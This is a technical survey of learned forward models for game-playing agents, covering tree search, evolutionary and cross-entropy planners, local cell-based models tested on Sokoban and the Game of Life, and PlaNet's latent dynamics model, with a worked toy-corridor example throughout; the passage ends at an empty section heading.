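# Learned forward models for planning in unfamiliar games

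## Games, forward models and planning

A forward model predicts the next state of a game, and usually the reward, from the current state and an action. A program with a forward model can test plans before it moves. It copies the current state, simulates a sequence of actions in the copy, records the outcome, and repeats this with other sequences until time runs out. Chess programs can do this because programmers have written the rules of chess into them. In an unfamiliar game, the program isn't given the rules, so it has to learn its forward model from what it observes while playing. Learned forward models include lookup tables for grid puzzles, neural networks trained on video-game screens, and programs written by language models.

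*A Local Approach to Forward Model Learning* (Lucas, Dockhorn and colleagues, 2019) gives two reasons for wanting such a model. First, planning algorithms can use it to play many games sensibly straight away, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, needs long practice first. This use is called planning at decision time, in which the agent searches before each real move. Second, the model can generate far more practice than the real game would. This use is called training in imagination, in which the agent practises inside the model and afterwards acts without searching.

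### States, observations and values

One example game takes place in a corridor of six cells that hold, from left to right, a wall, the player, a box, bare floor, a target and another wall. The player can move left or right. Walking into the box pushes it one cell if the cell beyond is free, but the player cannot pull it back. Moving right twice puts the box on the target, which wins the game. A lamp above the corridor blinks at random and has no effect on the game. The player loses if they have not won by the sixth move, and the screen shows no move counter.

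Before a win only three arrangements of player and box can occur:

| Arrangement | After left | After right |
|---|---|---|
| Start: wall, player, box, floor, target, wall | Start | Pushed |
| Pushed: wall, floor, player, box, target, wall | Stepped back | Win |
| Stepped back: wall, player, floor, box, target, wall | Stepped back | Pushed |

The state of a game is everything about the present that affects what can happen next. In the corridor, that means the positions of the player and box, whether the lamp is lit, and the number of moves made. An observation is what the agent receives, here the screen, which shows the positions and the lamp but not the move count. A game is partially observable when observations leave out part of the state. The corridor has 30 unfinished states but only six different screens. Suppose the screen shows the pushed arrangement with the lamp lit, and the player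 moves left. The game continues if that was the second move, but the player has lost if it was the sixth.

A reward is a number that the agent receives after an action: here 1 for the winning move and 0 for every other. A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The value of a state under a policy is the total reward that the agent can expect from there on, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

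$$V^{\pi}(s) = E[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots]$$

With γ = 0.9, the policy "always move right" gives the start of the corridor a value of 0.9, because the single reward arrives on the second move. A policy that flips a fair coin for each move does worse. It wins exactly when it moves right twice in a row, which happens in 43 of the 64 possible sequences of six flips, so its value without a discount is 43/64, or about 0.67.

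Most of the literature combines these pieces in a Markov decision process. *Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Świechowski, Godlewski and colleagues, 2021) defines one as a set of states, the actions available in each, a transition function giving the probability that action *a* leads from state *s* to state *s′*, and a reward for reaching *s′*. In a deterministic game every such probability is 1 or 0, so a forward model can return just the next state. The table above is a deterministic forward model of the player and the box. The lamp needs a stochastic model, which returns either the probabilities of the possible next states or one state drawn according to those probabilities. A single draw is enough for most planners, since they can sample again.

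A world model combines a forward model with components that turn observations into states and predict rewards, observations or the end of the game. The distinction matters when the screen does not show the state, because an agent cannot use a table of transitions without knowing which state it is in.

A rollout is a sequence of actions simulated in a forward model instead of played in the real game, and the planning horizon is the number of steps it covers. At the start of the corridor, left and right score the same with a horizon of one because neither move brings a reward, but a horizon of two is long enough for a rollout to reach the win.

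Trying all 64 sequences of six moves would solve the corridor, but exhaustive search fails almost everywhere else. In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) calculated that looking one second ahead in games on the Atari 2600, an early home console with 18 possible joystick actions and 60 frames a second, takes about 10^75 simulated steps. A planner therefore has to choose which rollouts to run. Lucas and colleagues call algorithms that decide from the statistics of many rollouts "statistical forward planning", and the next two planners are their examples.

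### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree whose nodes are states and whose branches are actions. For each action it has tried, it records the number of tries and the average result. Each iteration has four phases. In selection, the algorithm moves down the existing tree from the current state. In expansion, it adds a new node where that path ends. In simulation, it plays random actions from the new node to the end of the game. In backpropagation, it adds the outcome to the statistics of every action along the path.

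Selection is the delicate phase. An action with a poor average may have been unlucky, and an action with a good one deserves a closer look. The usual compromise is a formula called UCT, which Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, introduced in 2006. They treated each node as a row of gambling machines with unknown payouts. After trying every action once, the algorithm picks the one with the highest

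$$Q(s,a) + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

Here Q(s,a) is the average result of action *a* in state *s*, N(s) is the number of visits to *s*, and N(s,a) is the number of times the algorithm chose *a* in *s*. The second term grows when the algorithm visits *s* and chooses a different action. Świechowski and colleagues give √2 as the usual first choice for C when results lie between 0 and 1.

Here are the first four iterations in the corridor, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0, with plausible luck in the random moves:

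| Iteration | First move | Moves that follow | Result | Average for right | Average for left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | win | 1 | none yet |
| 2 | left | left, right, left, right, left | loss | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | right | left, left, right, left, right | loss | 1/2 | 0 |
| 4 | right | right | win | 2/3 | 0 |

Before the third iteration, the formula gives right a score of 2.18 and left 1.18, so the search goes right. Before the fourth, right still leads, by 1.55 to 1.48. Before the fifth, left leads by 1.67 to 1.63, so the search tries left again, although that move has never led to a win. This is correct because a left move at the start wastes a turn, but five turns remain and two are enough to win. Without a discount, both first moves are therefore worth exactly 1. A discount breaks the tie in favour of right.

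When time runs out, the agent plays the move with the best average (some versions take the most visited) and starts a new search from the state it reaches. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that for games of bounded length, the probability of choosing a wrong move at the root falls to zero as the number of iterations grows. This guarantee applies to the game as the forward model represents it, so if the model is wrong, the search converges just as reliably on a move that may not be the best one in the real game.

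Randomness makes the search tree wider. If the corridor search gives each lamp state a separate node, every move has two possible outcomes, and the 64 move sequences become up to 4,096 histories. Histories with the same moves differ only in the lamp's state. An "open-loop" search avoids this growth by storing no states. Each of its nodes stands for the actions that led to it, whatever their outcomes. *General Video Game AI* (Perez-Liebana, Liu and colleagues, 2018), a survey of the framework of that name, reports that an open-loop method called OLETS won the first General Video Game AI competition, a 2014 contest on simple arcade games.

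### Rolling horizon evolution

Rolling horizon evolution evolves whole sequences of actions by mutation and selection, without building a search tree. It measures each sequence's fitness by simulating it in the forward model and scoring the resulting state with a heuristic, which is a rough evaluation rule. After the last generation, the agent plays only the first action of the best sequence, then repeats the process from the new state with the horizon moved one step forward.

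Lucas and colleagues use about the simplest version, with a single sequence. The algorithm mutates a copy of the sequence and keeps the copy if its final state scores better. In the corridor, suppose the score is minus the distance from box to target and the plan is three moves long. If the first random plan is left, right, left, it pushes the box once and leaves it one cell short of the target, for a score of −1. A mutation then changes the last move to right, and the new plan wins with a score of 0. The copy replaces the original, and the agent plays its first move, left.

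That move is wasted. The plan right, right, left would have won sooner, but the score depends only on the final state, so both plans score the same. Little is lost, because the algorithm uses a shift buffer. Instead of starting afresh, it drops the move it has just played, shifts the rest forward and adds a random move at the end. The next plan therefore begins with right, right, and the agent wins on its third move.

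Larger versions keep a population and also recombine sequences. The sample agent that comes with the General Video Game AI framework evolves ten sequences of ten actions each. Perez-Liebana and colleagues summarise a study of 20 of the framework's games in which increasing either the population size or the sequence length led to more wins. If the population is so large that there is time for only one generation, the method becomes random search, which did better than evolution in some games. A shift buffer combined with random rollouts at the end of each sequence raised the victory rate by about 20 percentage points in one set of experiments, but another group, using different games, found no gain from the buffer. Such results depend heavily on which games are tested.

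### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method also works on whole plans, but it improves a probability distribution over them. It samples a batch of plans, scores each one in the forward model, keeps the best few (the elites), refits the distribution to make plans like them more likely, and repeats. *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models* (2025), which uses the method to plan in a learned model, traces it to work Rubinstein published in 1999.

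Most users apply the method to continuous actions, such as the force on a robot's joint, and use a bell curve for each step of the plan. In a typical recent setup, *LeWorldModel* (2026), which learns a model from pixels, samples 300 sequences per round, keeps the 30 best as elites, and after 30 rounds uses the mean of the last distribution as the plan. The method also works with discrete moves, since *Follow the Winners* (2026) defines it for any family of distributions that can be refit to the elites.

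In the corridor, each step of a three-move plan has its own probability of "right", initially 1/2. If a batch of eight contains each possible plan once, three of them win: right-right-right, right-right-left and left-right-right. Refitting to these elites changes the probability of right to 2/3 for the first step, 1 for the second and 2/3 for the third. This raises the probability of drawing a winning plan from 3/8 to 8/9. The losing plan left-right-left still has probability 1/9 because the method refits each step separately and cannot represent "right at either the first step or the third". The second step can never again be left, which is harmless here, but with a small batch and a less lucky draw, the same calculation can permanently fix a bad move.

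As with evolution, the agent usually plays the first action and plans again, which engineers call model predictive control. *Model-Predictive Control via Cross-Entropy and Gradient-Based Optimization* (2020) explains that replanning after every real step lets the agent correct for errors in the model's predictions. *LeWorldModel* acknowledges that the method becomes hard to apply when the action space is large.

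### Who supplies the rules

All three planners need to be given a forward model. How the agent gets one depends on the test setting, and researchers have used the term "general game playing" for settings that differ a good deal on this point.

In the original sense, the agent receives the rules in writing. The annual General Game Playing competition, which began in 2005, hands each program a description in the Game Description Language (GDL), a logical notation, and the program then plays a game that its author has never seen. Thielscher (2010), in *A General Game Description Language for Incomplete Information Games*, lists the eight keywords of the language. They name the players, the facts that hold at the start and in the current position, the legal moves and the moves made, the facts that hold next, the end of the game and the points. A GDL rule for the push in the corridor, with the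 cells numbered 1 to 6, might read:

`next(at(box,Z)) <= does(player,right) & true(at(player,X)) & true(at(box,Y)) & succ(X,Y) & succ(Y,Z) & distinct(Z,6)`

Under this rule, the box will be at Z if the player moves right, Z is not the far wall, and the player, the box and Z are in three consecutive cells. A full set of such rules becomes a forward model once a program can reason with it. Świechowski and colleagues note that every winner of the competition since 2007 has relied on simulating the game.

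Standard GDL could describe the boxes and walls but not the whole corridor game, because it covers only deterministic games in which the players know the complete position. Thielscher's extension, GDL-II, adds two keywords. One introduces a player who moves at random, which can represent the lamp. The other specifies what each player sees, so the rules can include a count that the screen doesn't show. An agent that has read those rules would know the limit and could work out the hidden count by keeping track of its own moves.

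The General Video Game AI framework, or GVGAI, moved to small two-dimensional arcade games, with 120 single-player games by the time of the 2018 survey. The Video Game Description Language defines each game through its objects, the effects of their collisions and the conditions for ending. Agents never see these definitions. (Świechowski and colleagues write that GVGAI agents play from rules given to them at run time, but the survey, written by people who built the framework, explicitly states that they do not.) The planning tracks instead give agents a simulator. An agent can copy the current state, apply an action and inspect the result, as many times as it can in the 40 milliseconds allowed for each move. In the corridor, the copied state would include the hidden count, so a rollout of six left moves would end in a loss and the agent could discover the limit without losing the actual game.

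These games are hard even with a perfect simulator. The survey describes an experiment in which Monte Carlo tree search had up to 30 times the normal budget but improved only marginally, mostly by losing less often rather than winning more.

In GVGAI's learning track, agents have no access to the simulator. They still receive the objects' positions and an image of the screen, but they must learn by playing the game repeatedly. In the 2018 edition, the winning entry averaged −2, 1 and −1 points on the three test levels of the first game. OLETS, which the organisers ran for comparison with access to the simulator, averaged 41.7, 48.6 and 3.1. One learner, a deep Q-network (a neural network that estimates the value of each action), beat OLETS on the first of those levels with 61.5 points, but scored −1 and 0.3 on the others. The survey attributes the high score to the first test level's close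 resemblance to a training level.

That result depends on the difference between an unseen level and an unseen game. Every GVGAI game has five levels, which *Best Agent Identification for General Game Playing* (2025) describes as sharing the same mechanics but differing in the number and starting positions of objects. An unseen level is therefore a new layout under known rules, while an unseen game has new rules, so what an agent learned about the old ones may be useless.

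The Arcade Learning Environment of Bellemare and colleagues also supports agents with and without a forward model, using commercial games. In its reinforcement-learning setting, the agent gets a screen of 160 by 210 pixels and the change in score, but no model of the game. A single screen does not show which way a ball is moving, so the games are usually partially observable. The software can also save and restore the state of the emulated console, so planning agents can use the emulator as a perfect forward model. Bellemare and colleagues tested both learners and two search methods. Tree search with UCT scored 290,700 on the game Asterix, against 987 for the best learner, and 22,610 against 3,365 on Zaxxon. Between them, the two search methods beat the learners and the simple baselines on 49 of 55 games. The comparison somewhat favors search, because the learners were linear methods from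 before deep learning was applied to Atari, and each search decision took around 15 seconds in games that called for 12 decisions per second of play. Still, gaps this large explain why researchers try to learn a forward model when they are not given one.

An agent that has neither a game's rules nor a simulator must build its own substitute, either by training a neural network or by working out written rules from observed play. Agents face this problem in ARC-AGI-3, a recent set of games with no stated rules.

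### What a model of the corridor must represent

What would an agent's model have to contain if the agent faced the corridor with only the screen and its two actions?

A forward model would first need to predict the push. One move right from the start changes three cells: the player's cell becomes floor, the box's cell becomes the player, and the floor cell beyond becomes the box. That last cell is two places away from the player. How much of the area around a cell does a model need as input to predict it? And would a model trained on only one box in one corridor predict that the next box behaves the same way?

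By contrast, no model can predict the lamp, and one that predicts a single next screen will get the lamp wrong about half the time, however long it trains. Yet a planner using a model that ignored the lamp would still choose exactly the right moves. Whether a learning method wastes training on the lamp depends on what its designers train the model to predict.

The hidden count is harder to learn because the same action on the same screen can lead to different outcomes. A model that sees only the current screen can at best assign a probability to a loss. A model with memory could learn to count, but only if it has seen games that reach the sixth move. An agent that wins every game in two moves never collects an example of the rule.

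## Local models: predicting each cell from its neighbours

A push in the corridor changes only three cells, and each cell's next value depends only on the action and nearby cells. Many grid games work this way. A local model exploits this by predicting each cell of the next state separately, from the action and a small patch of the current state around that cell.

Dockhorn, Lucas and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Local Forward Models on Unforgiving Games*, define such a model formally. Let T(x,y)ₜ be the tile at position (x,y) at time t, Aₜ the player's action, and N(x,y)ₜ the tiles in the neighbourhood of (x,y), including the centre. The model is a function f that gives the next tile:

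$$T(x,y)_{t+1} = f\big(N(x,y)_t,\ A_t\big)$$

They tried two shapes of neighbourhood, each with an adjustable span s. The cross takes in cells up to s steps away in the same row or column, and the square takes in everything within s rows and s columns:

$$N_{cross}(x,y) = \{T(x+i,y) : |i| \le s\} \cup \{T(x,y+j) : |j| \le s\}$$

$$N_{square}(x,y) = \{T(x+i,y+j) : |i| \le s,\ |j| \le s\}$$

A cross-shaped neighbourhood of span s has 4s + 1 cells and a square one has (2s + 1)², so with a span of 2 the model takes 9 or 25 cells as input.

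To predict a whole state, the program applies f to each cell and combines the results. To learn f, it splits every observed transition into one example per cell. Lucas and colleagues work out the gain for a 30 by 30 grid. A learner that maps whole states to whole states gets one training example from each transition, with 900 inputs and 900 outputs. A local learner with a 3 by 3 square gets 900 examples, each with nine inputs and one output. Many of these will be duplicates, because empty regions look alike, but the local learner also has a far smaller function to learn.

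Almost any classification method can learn f. The simplest is a hash map, a lookup table that stores how often each tile followed each combination of neighbourhood and action. It predicts the most frequent tile, and for a new combination it predicts that the cell will stay the same. A decision tree tests individual inputs, such as whether the cell to the left holds a box. It can ignore cells that don't affect the result, so it can often predict correctly for neighbourhoods that weren't in the training data.

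### How far the model must look

In the corridor, a span of 1 covers a cell and the cells on either side of it. Here is what happens to the target cell when the player moves right:

| Arrangement before the move | Span 1 around the target | Span 2 around the target | Target cell afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed | box, target, wall | player, box, target, wall, outside | box on target |
| Stepped back | box, target, wall | floor, box, target, wall, outside | target |

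With a span of 1, the two inputs are identical, so no learner can tell the outcomes apart. Suppose a hash map is trained on the games of a player who chooses each move by coin flip. Over the 64 possible sequences of six flips, the box arrives on the target 43 times and fails to arrive 31 times, so the hash map predicts that it arrives. From the stepped-back arrangement, the model then predicts an immediate win with two boxes in the corridor. It correctly leaves the old box in place but adds a new one on the target.

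A span of 2 removes the ambiguity because it includes the cell where the player would have to stand to push the box. It also covers the case where a player pushes a box that is already against a wall. The player then stays put, and predicting this for the player's own cell requires information about the wall two cells away. This case cannot occur in the corridor because the game ends as soon as the box reaches the far wall. Cells further away don't matter because the player can push only one box at a time. In two dimensions, all the relevant cells lie in a straight line, so a cross-shaped neighbourhood is enough.

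### The Game of Life

Lucas and colleagues first tested local models on the Game of Life, which suits them perfectly. It is a grid of cells that are alive or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. They made this a one-player game by letting the player flip one cell or do nothing before each update, and using the number of live cells as the score. The program applied the flip to the grid directly, so the model had to learn only the update rule.

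Nine cells with two values each can form 2⁹ = 512 patterns, so the complete rule fits in a table of 512 rows. A lookup table made perfect predictions after 20 observed transitions, and a decision tree needed fewer. After a single transition, the tree was already good enough for a rolling horizon agent to reach around 80% of its performance with a perfect model.

For comparison, Lucas and colleagues trained a deep convolutional autoencoder, a network that compresses the whole grid into a vector and predicts the next grid from it. The autoencoder worked on 10 by 10 and 20 by 20 grids, but on a 30 by 30 grid its accuracy was still low after 100,000 transitions. They call these experiments preliminary, and the compression probably caused much of the inaccuracy. In *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?*, Guo and Liu (2026) trained an ordinary convolutional network,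 which computes each cell from small windows and does not compress the grid this way. It predicted the Game of Life without error in every test, although the grid was only 8 by 8.

Lucas and colleagues also gave the agent tables with some of the 512 patterns missing. Prediction errors fell roughly in proportion to the number of known patterns, but the score rose slowly until the table held about 80% of the patterns, then steeply. Even with 480 patterns and settings tuned for that model, the agent did clearly worse than with all 512. Tuning tended to result in shorter action sequences for the incomplete model, because errors accumulate over a long rollout.

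### Sokoban

A wrong move in the Game of Life usually does only temporary harm, but in Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle that the corridor imitates, a box pushed into a corner stays there. Dockhorn and colleagues collected training data from an agent that moved at random through ten levels, playing each one 100 times for 100 steps. They tested the models on unseen levels, one easy and ten hard. They measured the share of tiles predicted correctly one step ahead and the average number of boxes that a rolling horizon agent got onto targets when planning with the model.

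With the true rules, the agent scored 2.96 on the easy level and 0.89 on the hard ones. With a static model, which always predicts that nothing will change, it scored 0.40 and 0.64. The learned models gave these results, with tile accuracy first and score second:

| Neighbourhood | Hash map, easy | Hash map, hard | Decision tree, easy | Decision tree, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross, span 1 | 99.30%, 0.73 | 99.65%, 0.64 | 99.59%, 0.00 | 99.73%, 0.67 |
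| Cross, span 2 | 97.99%, 0.42 | 98.94%, 0.65 | 99.91%, 1.11 | 99.97%, 0.80 |
| Cross, span 3 | 97.71%, 0.41 | 98.69%, 0.65 | 99.90%, 0.75 | 99.95%, 0.78 |
| Square, span 1 | 98.22%, 0.35 | 99.19%, 0.65 | 99.72%, 0.00 | 99.75%, 0.63 |
| Square, span 2 | 97.73%, 0.43 | 98.64%, 0.64 | 99.75%, 1.06 | 99.88%, 0.63 |
| Square, span 3 | 97.70%, 0.46 | 98.63%, 0.65 | 99.81%, 0.66 | 99.85%, 0.67 |

On the hard levels, every hash map scored 0.64 or 0.65, about the same as predicting no change. Several decision trees did no better. The tree that used a square neighbourhood of span 2 predicted 99.88% of tiles correctly but scored 0.63.

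The accuracies are high because a move changes very few tiles. A step onto free floor changes two, a push changes three, and a blocked move changes none. Suppose that 100 random moves on a 10 by 10 level include 40 blocked moves, 50 steps and 10 pushes. Together they change the tile in 130 of 10,000 tile predictions, so the static model, which always predicts no change, is 98.7% accurate. A model that predicted every step correctly but predicted no change for every push would get only 30 tiles wrong and be 99.7% accurate, yet an agent couldn't use it to plan a push.

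The two trees with a span of 1 had about that accuracy, and on the easy level they scored 0, which is worse than the static model. The static model can do better because it makes all plans seem equally good, so the agent wanders and occasionally pushes a box onto a target by accident. A model that predicts pushes wrongly can keep the agent committed to a useless plan.

As the hash maps' neighbourhood grew from 5 cells to 49, the number of distinct patterns in the training data rose from 5,000 to 303,200, and a pattern in a new level became less likely to match a stored one. A hash map predicts no change when it finds no match, so the wider its neighbourhood, the more it behaves like the static model.

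The best model on both test sets was the decision tree with a cross of span 2, the neighbourhood that the corridor requires. It was also the smallest tree, with 459 nodes, but its score on the easy level was well under half the score obtained with the true rules. A plan can still be useful despite the model's errors. Dockhorn and colleagues show a rollout in which a learned model matched the real game for nine moves and diverged on the tenth. After the eleventh move, the predicted level contained several copies of the player, but the model had correctly predicted that a box would reach a target during the rollout, so the plan would still have earned a point.

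### Arcade games

Work on learned models for GVGAI games began with rules about objects. In *Forward Model Approximation for General Video Game Learning* (2018), Dockhorn and Apeldoorn modelled the player and nearby objects with hierarchical knowledge bases, in which specific rules override general ones as exceptions. According to Lucas and colleagues, these models improved the play of Monte Carlo tree search and breadth-first search, even though they covered few features and predicted the next state with limited accuracy. Ensembles of decision trees later predicted more accurately, but used features that had been filtered beforehand.

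Lucas and colleagues then tried plain 3 by 3 patterns on two GVGAI games, Aliens (a variant of Space Invaders) and Missile Command (in which the player protects cities from falling missiles). A basic rolling horizon agent with the true model wins every game of Aliens and every game on the first level of Missile Command. With the learned model, the same agent played no better than random, and sometimes worse.

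Each cell in Aliens can take seven values, so a 3 by 3 patch has 7⁹, or over 40 million, possible patterns. Simple rules, such as allowing only one player, cut this to about two million, but the agents encountered at most 2,300 of them in 1,000 games. More data would not have solved the main problem, which is that a single screen omits some of the information needed for prediction. The aliens may be moving left or right, and a patch of one screen does not show which. In Missile Command, the player's ship can fly off the screen and come back, and a program given only the grid will treat its absence as a loss.

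Dockhorn and Lucas (2020), in *Local Forward Model Learning for GVGAI Games*, got further while starting from pixels. Their agent cuts the screen into equal squares and treats two squares as the same tile type if the correlation between their pixels is above 0.85. A decision tree predicts each tile from a cross-shaped neighbourhood. A separate model predicts the reward from the number of tiles of each type before and after the move, and the number that appeared or vanished.

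The agent trained on two levels of each game, along with mirrored and rotated copies. In the maze game labyrinth, it won every run on all five levels, including three it hadn't trained on. Four planners with the true model won at most a fifth of their runs on any of these levels. This doesn't mean the learned model was better than the real rules, because the agent used a breadth-first search that kept growing from one move to the next, which the other planners lacked. But the search would have failed if the model had been badly wrong about the maze.

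In golddigger, which has randomly moving enemies, the agent averaged 7.45 points on the first level, compared with 164.6 for the planner OLETS with the true model. Dockhorn and Lucas mainly blame the reward model, which did not learn that collecting gold and diamonds is rewarded.

Predicting cells independently also goes wrong when enemies move at random. Suppose an enemy moves up, down, left or right with equal probability. Each of the four cells around it has a 1/4 chance of containing the enemy next. If the model draws each cell separately, the chance of getting exactly one enemy is 4 × 1/4 × (3/4)³, or about 42%. The model produces no enemy 32% of the time and two or more 26% of the time. Dockhorn and Lucas suggest a repair operator, a step that corrects impossible states, but did not build one.

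### The Neural Game Engine

*Neural Game Engine* (Bamford and Lucas, 2020) builds locality into a neural network. The network converts each tile-sized square of the screen into a vector and adds an encoding of the action to every vector. It then updates each vector using those of the four adjacent cells, repeats this update n times with the same weights, and draws each tile from its final vector. A learned gate can copy a vector from any adjacent cell, which suits games where objects move one cell at a time. A second network predicts the reward.

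Repeating the update serves the same purpose as widening the neighbourhood. After one update, a cell's vector can hold information about adjacent cells, and after two, about cells two steps away. In Sokoban, networks limited to one update levelled off at much lower accuracy than networks with two, because information about a wall behind the box cannot reach the player's cell in one update.

The update doesn't depend on the size of the grid, so the trained network can run on levels of any size. On Sokoban levels from 30 by 30 up to 100 by 100, much larger than those in training, it predicted every tile correctly for 500 steps.

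Bamford and Lucas also tested it on other GVGAI games, ten in all. They used an F1 score, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 when there are no mistakes. The lowest tile score over 100 steps was 1.0 in four games (Sokoban, painter, clusters and zenpuzzle) and at least 0.97 in four more. It was 0.86 in realsokoban and 0.73 in Aliens, where enemies shoot at random. In clusters, the network predicted every tile correctly but failed completely on rewards, and Bamford and Lucas could not explain why.

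These results needed training runs of 1.28 million frames, far more data than a lookup table needs for the Game of Life. Bamford and Lucas also trained on random levels they generated for the purpose, whereas an agent in an unfamiliar game normally has to learn from the levels it is given.

### Locality in recent networks

A large network could in principle learn which cells matter. Guo and Liu tested how reliably this happens in cellular automata, which are grid systems such as the Game of Life. They gave each network eight frames of an 8 by 8 grid that followed a rule absent from its training, and had it predict the next eight. A standard convolutional network got 96.3% of cells right, but only 18.9% of its continuations were right in every cell.

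A small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, completed 25.8% of cellular automaton continuations correctly. Guo and Liu raised this to 99.9% by adding to the input for each cell its 3 by 3 neighbourhood in the previous frame. Making the transformer bigger helped less reliably. Without the extra input, a medium-sized version reached 85.6%, but two larger ones reached only 37.3% and 52.7%. The neighbourhood helped partly because it places each situation next to its outcome. These automata have no player and no goals, so the experiment tests only prediction.

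Local rules can also emerge in a network that nobody designed to have a forward model. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) analyses a network that learned Sokoban by model-free reinforcement learning. Some of its convolutional kernels encode the change in position that each action causes, which amounts to part of a transition model. The network uses these kernels to extend plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.

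### Where locality breaks down

Some rules depend on things far from the cell they affect. In the GVGAI game Race Bet, the player has to step on a tile whose colour matches the racer that will win, but the race takes place in another part of the screen. Inventories cause a similar problem, because a door may open only for a player who picked up a key much earlier. The Neural Game Engine can learn this rule if the player's tile changes to show the key. Otherwise, the network loses that information when it draws the next frame. It also can't learn the corridor's six-move limit, because no cell shows the count.

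For arcade games, Lucas and colleagues propose larger windows, several recent frames as input, or attention, a mechanism that lets a network learn which distant parts of the screen are relevant. Two frames are enough to show which way an alien is moving, but not whether the player collected a key a hundred moves ago. Larger windows need more data, as the Sokoban hash maps showed. Sometimes a better choice of symbols is enough. Dockhorn and colleagues used different symbols for a player on plain floor and a player on a target. A later agent by Dockhorn and Lucas worked from images that look the same in both cases, so Sokoban appeared partly random to it.

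*How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (Onoda, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) tested a lookup table much like the 2019 hash map on 20 ARC-AGI-3 games, which have screens of 64 by 64 cells. The table predicts each cell from what followed the same 3 by 3 neighbourhood and type of action earlier in the game. Copying the previous frame gets 98.8% of cells right, so the researchers scored only the cells that each game rule changes. They counted a rule as learned once average accuracy over all its occurrences so far reached 70% and stayed there. The table learned no further rules after about 100 occurrences. A transformer that had trained on other ARC-AGI-3 games, and kept learning after every move, learned 62% of the 69 rules within 100 occurrences, more than twice the share of the table or any other baseline. The 3 by 3 window may have been too small, since objects in these games can cover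 many cells, but the researchers did not report results for a wider one.

A model can also describe interactions between objects instead of cells. EMPA does this with written rules, and *AXIOM* (2025), by Heins and colleagues, does it with a statistical model. *AXIOM* assumes that a game consists of separate objects that rarely interact. *Natural Building Blocks for Structured World Models* (2025) describes AXIOM's four modules. The first groups pixels into objects, and the second identifies each object's type from features such as shape and colour. The third describes motion as a series of simple linear movements, and the fourth predicts when an object will switch from one movement to another, given the other objects, the latest action and the reward. Because the model tracks motion this way, its state includes an alien's direction. AXIOM learned ten simple arcade-style games as it played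 them, planning with rollouts in the model.

A model needs some form of memory to track hidden inventories. Bamford and Lucas suggest training a network to predict several steps ahead without converting its internal state back into an image between steps. That state could then carry information that isn't on the screen, such as a key or a move count.

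## PlaNet: planning in a learned latent space

A network that keeps an internal state from step to step can predict ahead without generating the screens in between. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019) used this idea to build the Deep Planning Network, or PlaNet, described in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*. PlaNet learns a forward model from images and chooses every action by searching that model with the cross-entropy method. They tested it on simulated robots rather than games, but its forward model later became the core of Dreamer, which does play games.

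### Why plan without images

PlaNet plans by predicting latent states instead of images. A latent state is a learned vector of 230 numbers that represents the state of the game and need not resemble the screen. A small network predicts the reward directly from this vector, so PlaNet never has to turn it back into an image during a search. Hafner (2019), in *Introducing PlaNet*, points out that converting images to vectors and back takes a lot of computation. Each image has 64 by 64 pixels in three colours, or 12,288 numbers. For one decision, the planner tries 10,000 action sequences of 12 steps, which takes 120,000 predictions. A model that predicted images would have to produce almost 1.5 billion numbers for each decision.

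Hafner also hoped that a compressed state would be easier to predict. When a ball rolls across the screen, many pixels change, but a vector that holds the ball's position and velocity changes in only a few entries. To check this, Hafner and colleagues froze a trained model and trained small networks to read the simulator's true positions, velocities and rewards from the model's latent state. The latent state contained most of that information, and the model predicted it accurately beyond the planner's 12-step horizon.

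### The recurrent state-space model

At step *t*, the agent receives an image *o*ₜ and a reward *r*ₜ after taking action *a*ₜ₋₁. PlaNet's world model, the recurrent state-space model (RSSM), has five parts. The symbol ~ means "drawn at random from".

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{memory:}\quad & h_t = f(h_{t-1}, s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\\
\text{stochastic state:}\quad & s_t \sim p(s_t \mid h_t)\\
\text{encoder:}\quad & s_t \sim q(s_t \mid h_t, o_t)\\
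\text{image predictor:}\quad & o_t \sim p(o_t \mid h_t, s_t)\\
\text{reward predictor:}\quad & r_t \sim p(r_t \mid h_t, s_t)
\end{aligned}$$

The memory *h* is a vector of 200 numbers. The function *f*, a type of recurrent network called a gated recurrent unit (GRU), computes it deterministically from the previous memory, the previous stochastic state and the latest action. The stochastic state *s* has 30 numbers. For each one, the model predicts the mean and width of a bell curve, then draws a value from that curve.

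The encoder outputs bell curves for the same 30 numbers, but it also uses the current image, so its curves can be narrower. In real play, the agent uses the encoder at every step. In a rollout there are no future images, so the model samples from *p*(*s*ₜ | *h*ₜ) instead and continues from that sample.

An image can influence the memory only through a random sample from the encoder. Hafner and colleagues designed the model this way because a direct connection would let the network copy images from its input to its output without learning to predict anything.

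The corridor shows what *h* and *s* each do. Suppose its screen goes blank when the player loses. Moving left from the pushed arrangement then blanks the screen on the sixth turn but not on the second. A model can predict both outcomes if *h* contains the hidden move count, because *f* can add one to the count at every step.

The memory doesn't help with the random lamp, but the stochastic state can handle it with a single number. The model predicts a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the image predictor draws a lit lamp if the value sampled from that curve is positive. Each rollout then contains a definite lamp state, lit about half the time.

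With only the memory, the model's best single guess under squared error would be a half-lit lamp, which never occurs. A model with only the stochastic state would have to carry the move count through a new random draw at every step. If each draw preserved the count with 90% probability, it would still be right after five moves only 59% of the time. Hafner and colleagues note that such a model could in theory shrink the randomness of some numbers to zero, but training may not find that solution.

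Memory also lets a model infer velocity, which a single screen of the arcade game Aliens doesn't show. In *Frozen in a Frame*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied the released versions of *LeWorldModel*, which encodes each frame separately. Linear readouts recovered positions from the resulting vectors almost perfectly but velocities no better than chance. Zhang and colleagues fixed this by adding a separate code for motion. They also tried a PlaNet-style recurrent predictor, and neither solution was consistently better across three simulated tasks. An advantage of the separate code is that researchers can read position and motion individually.

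### The training bound

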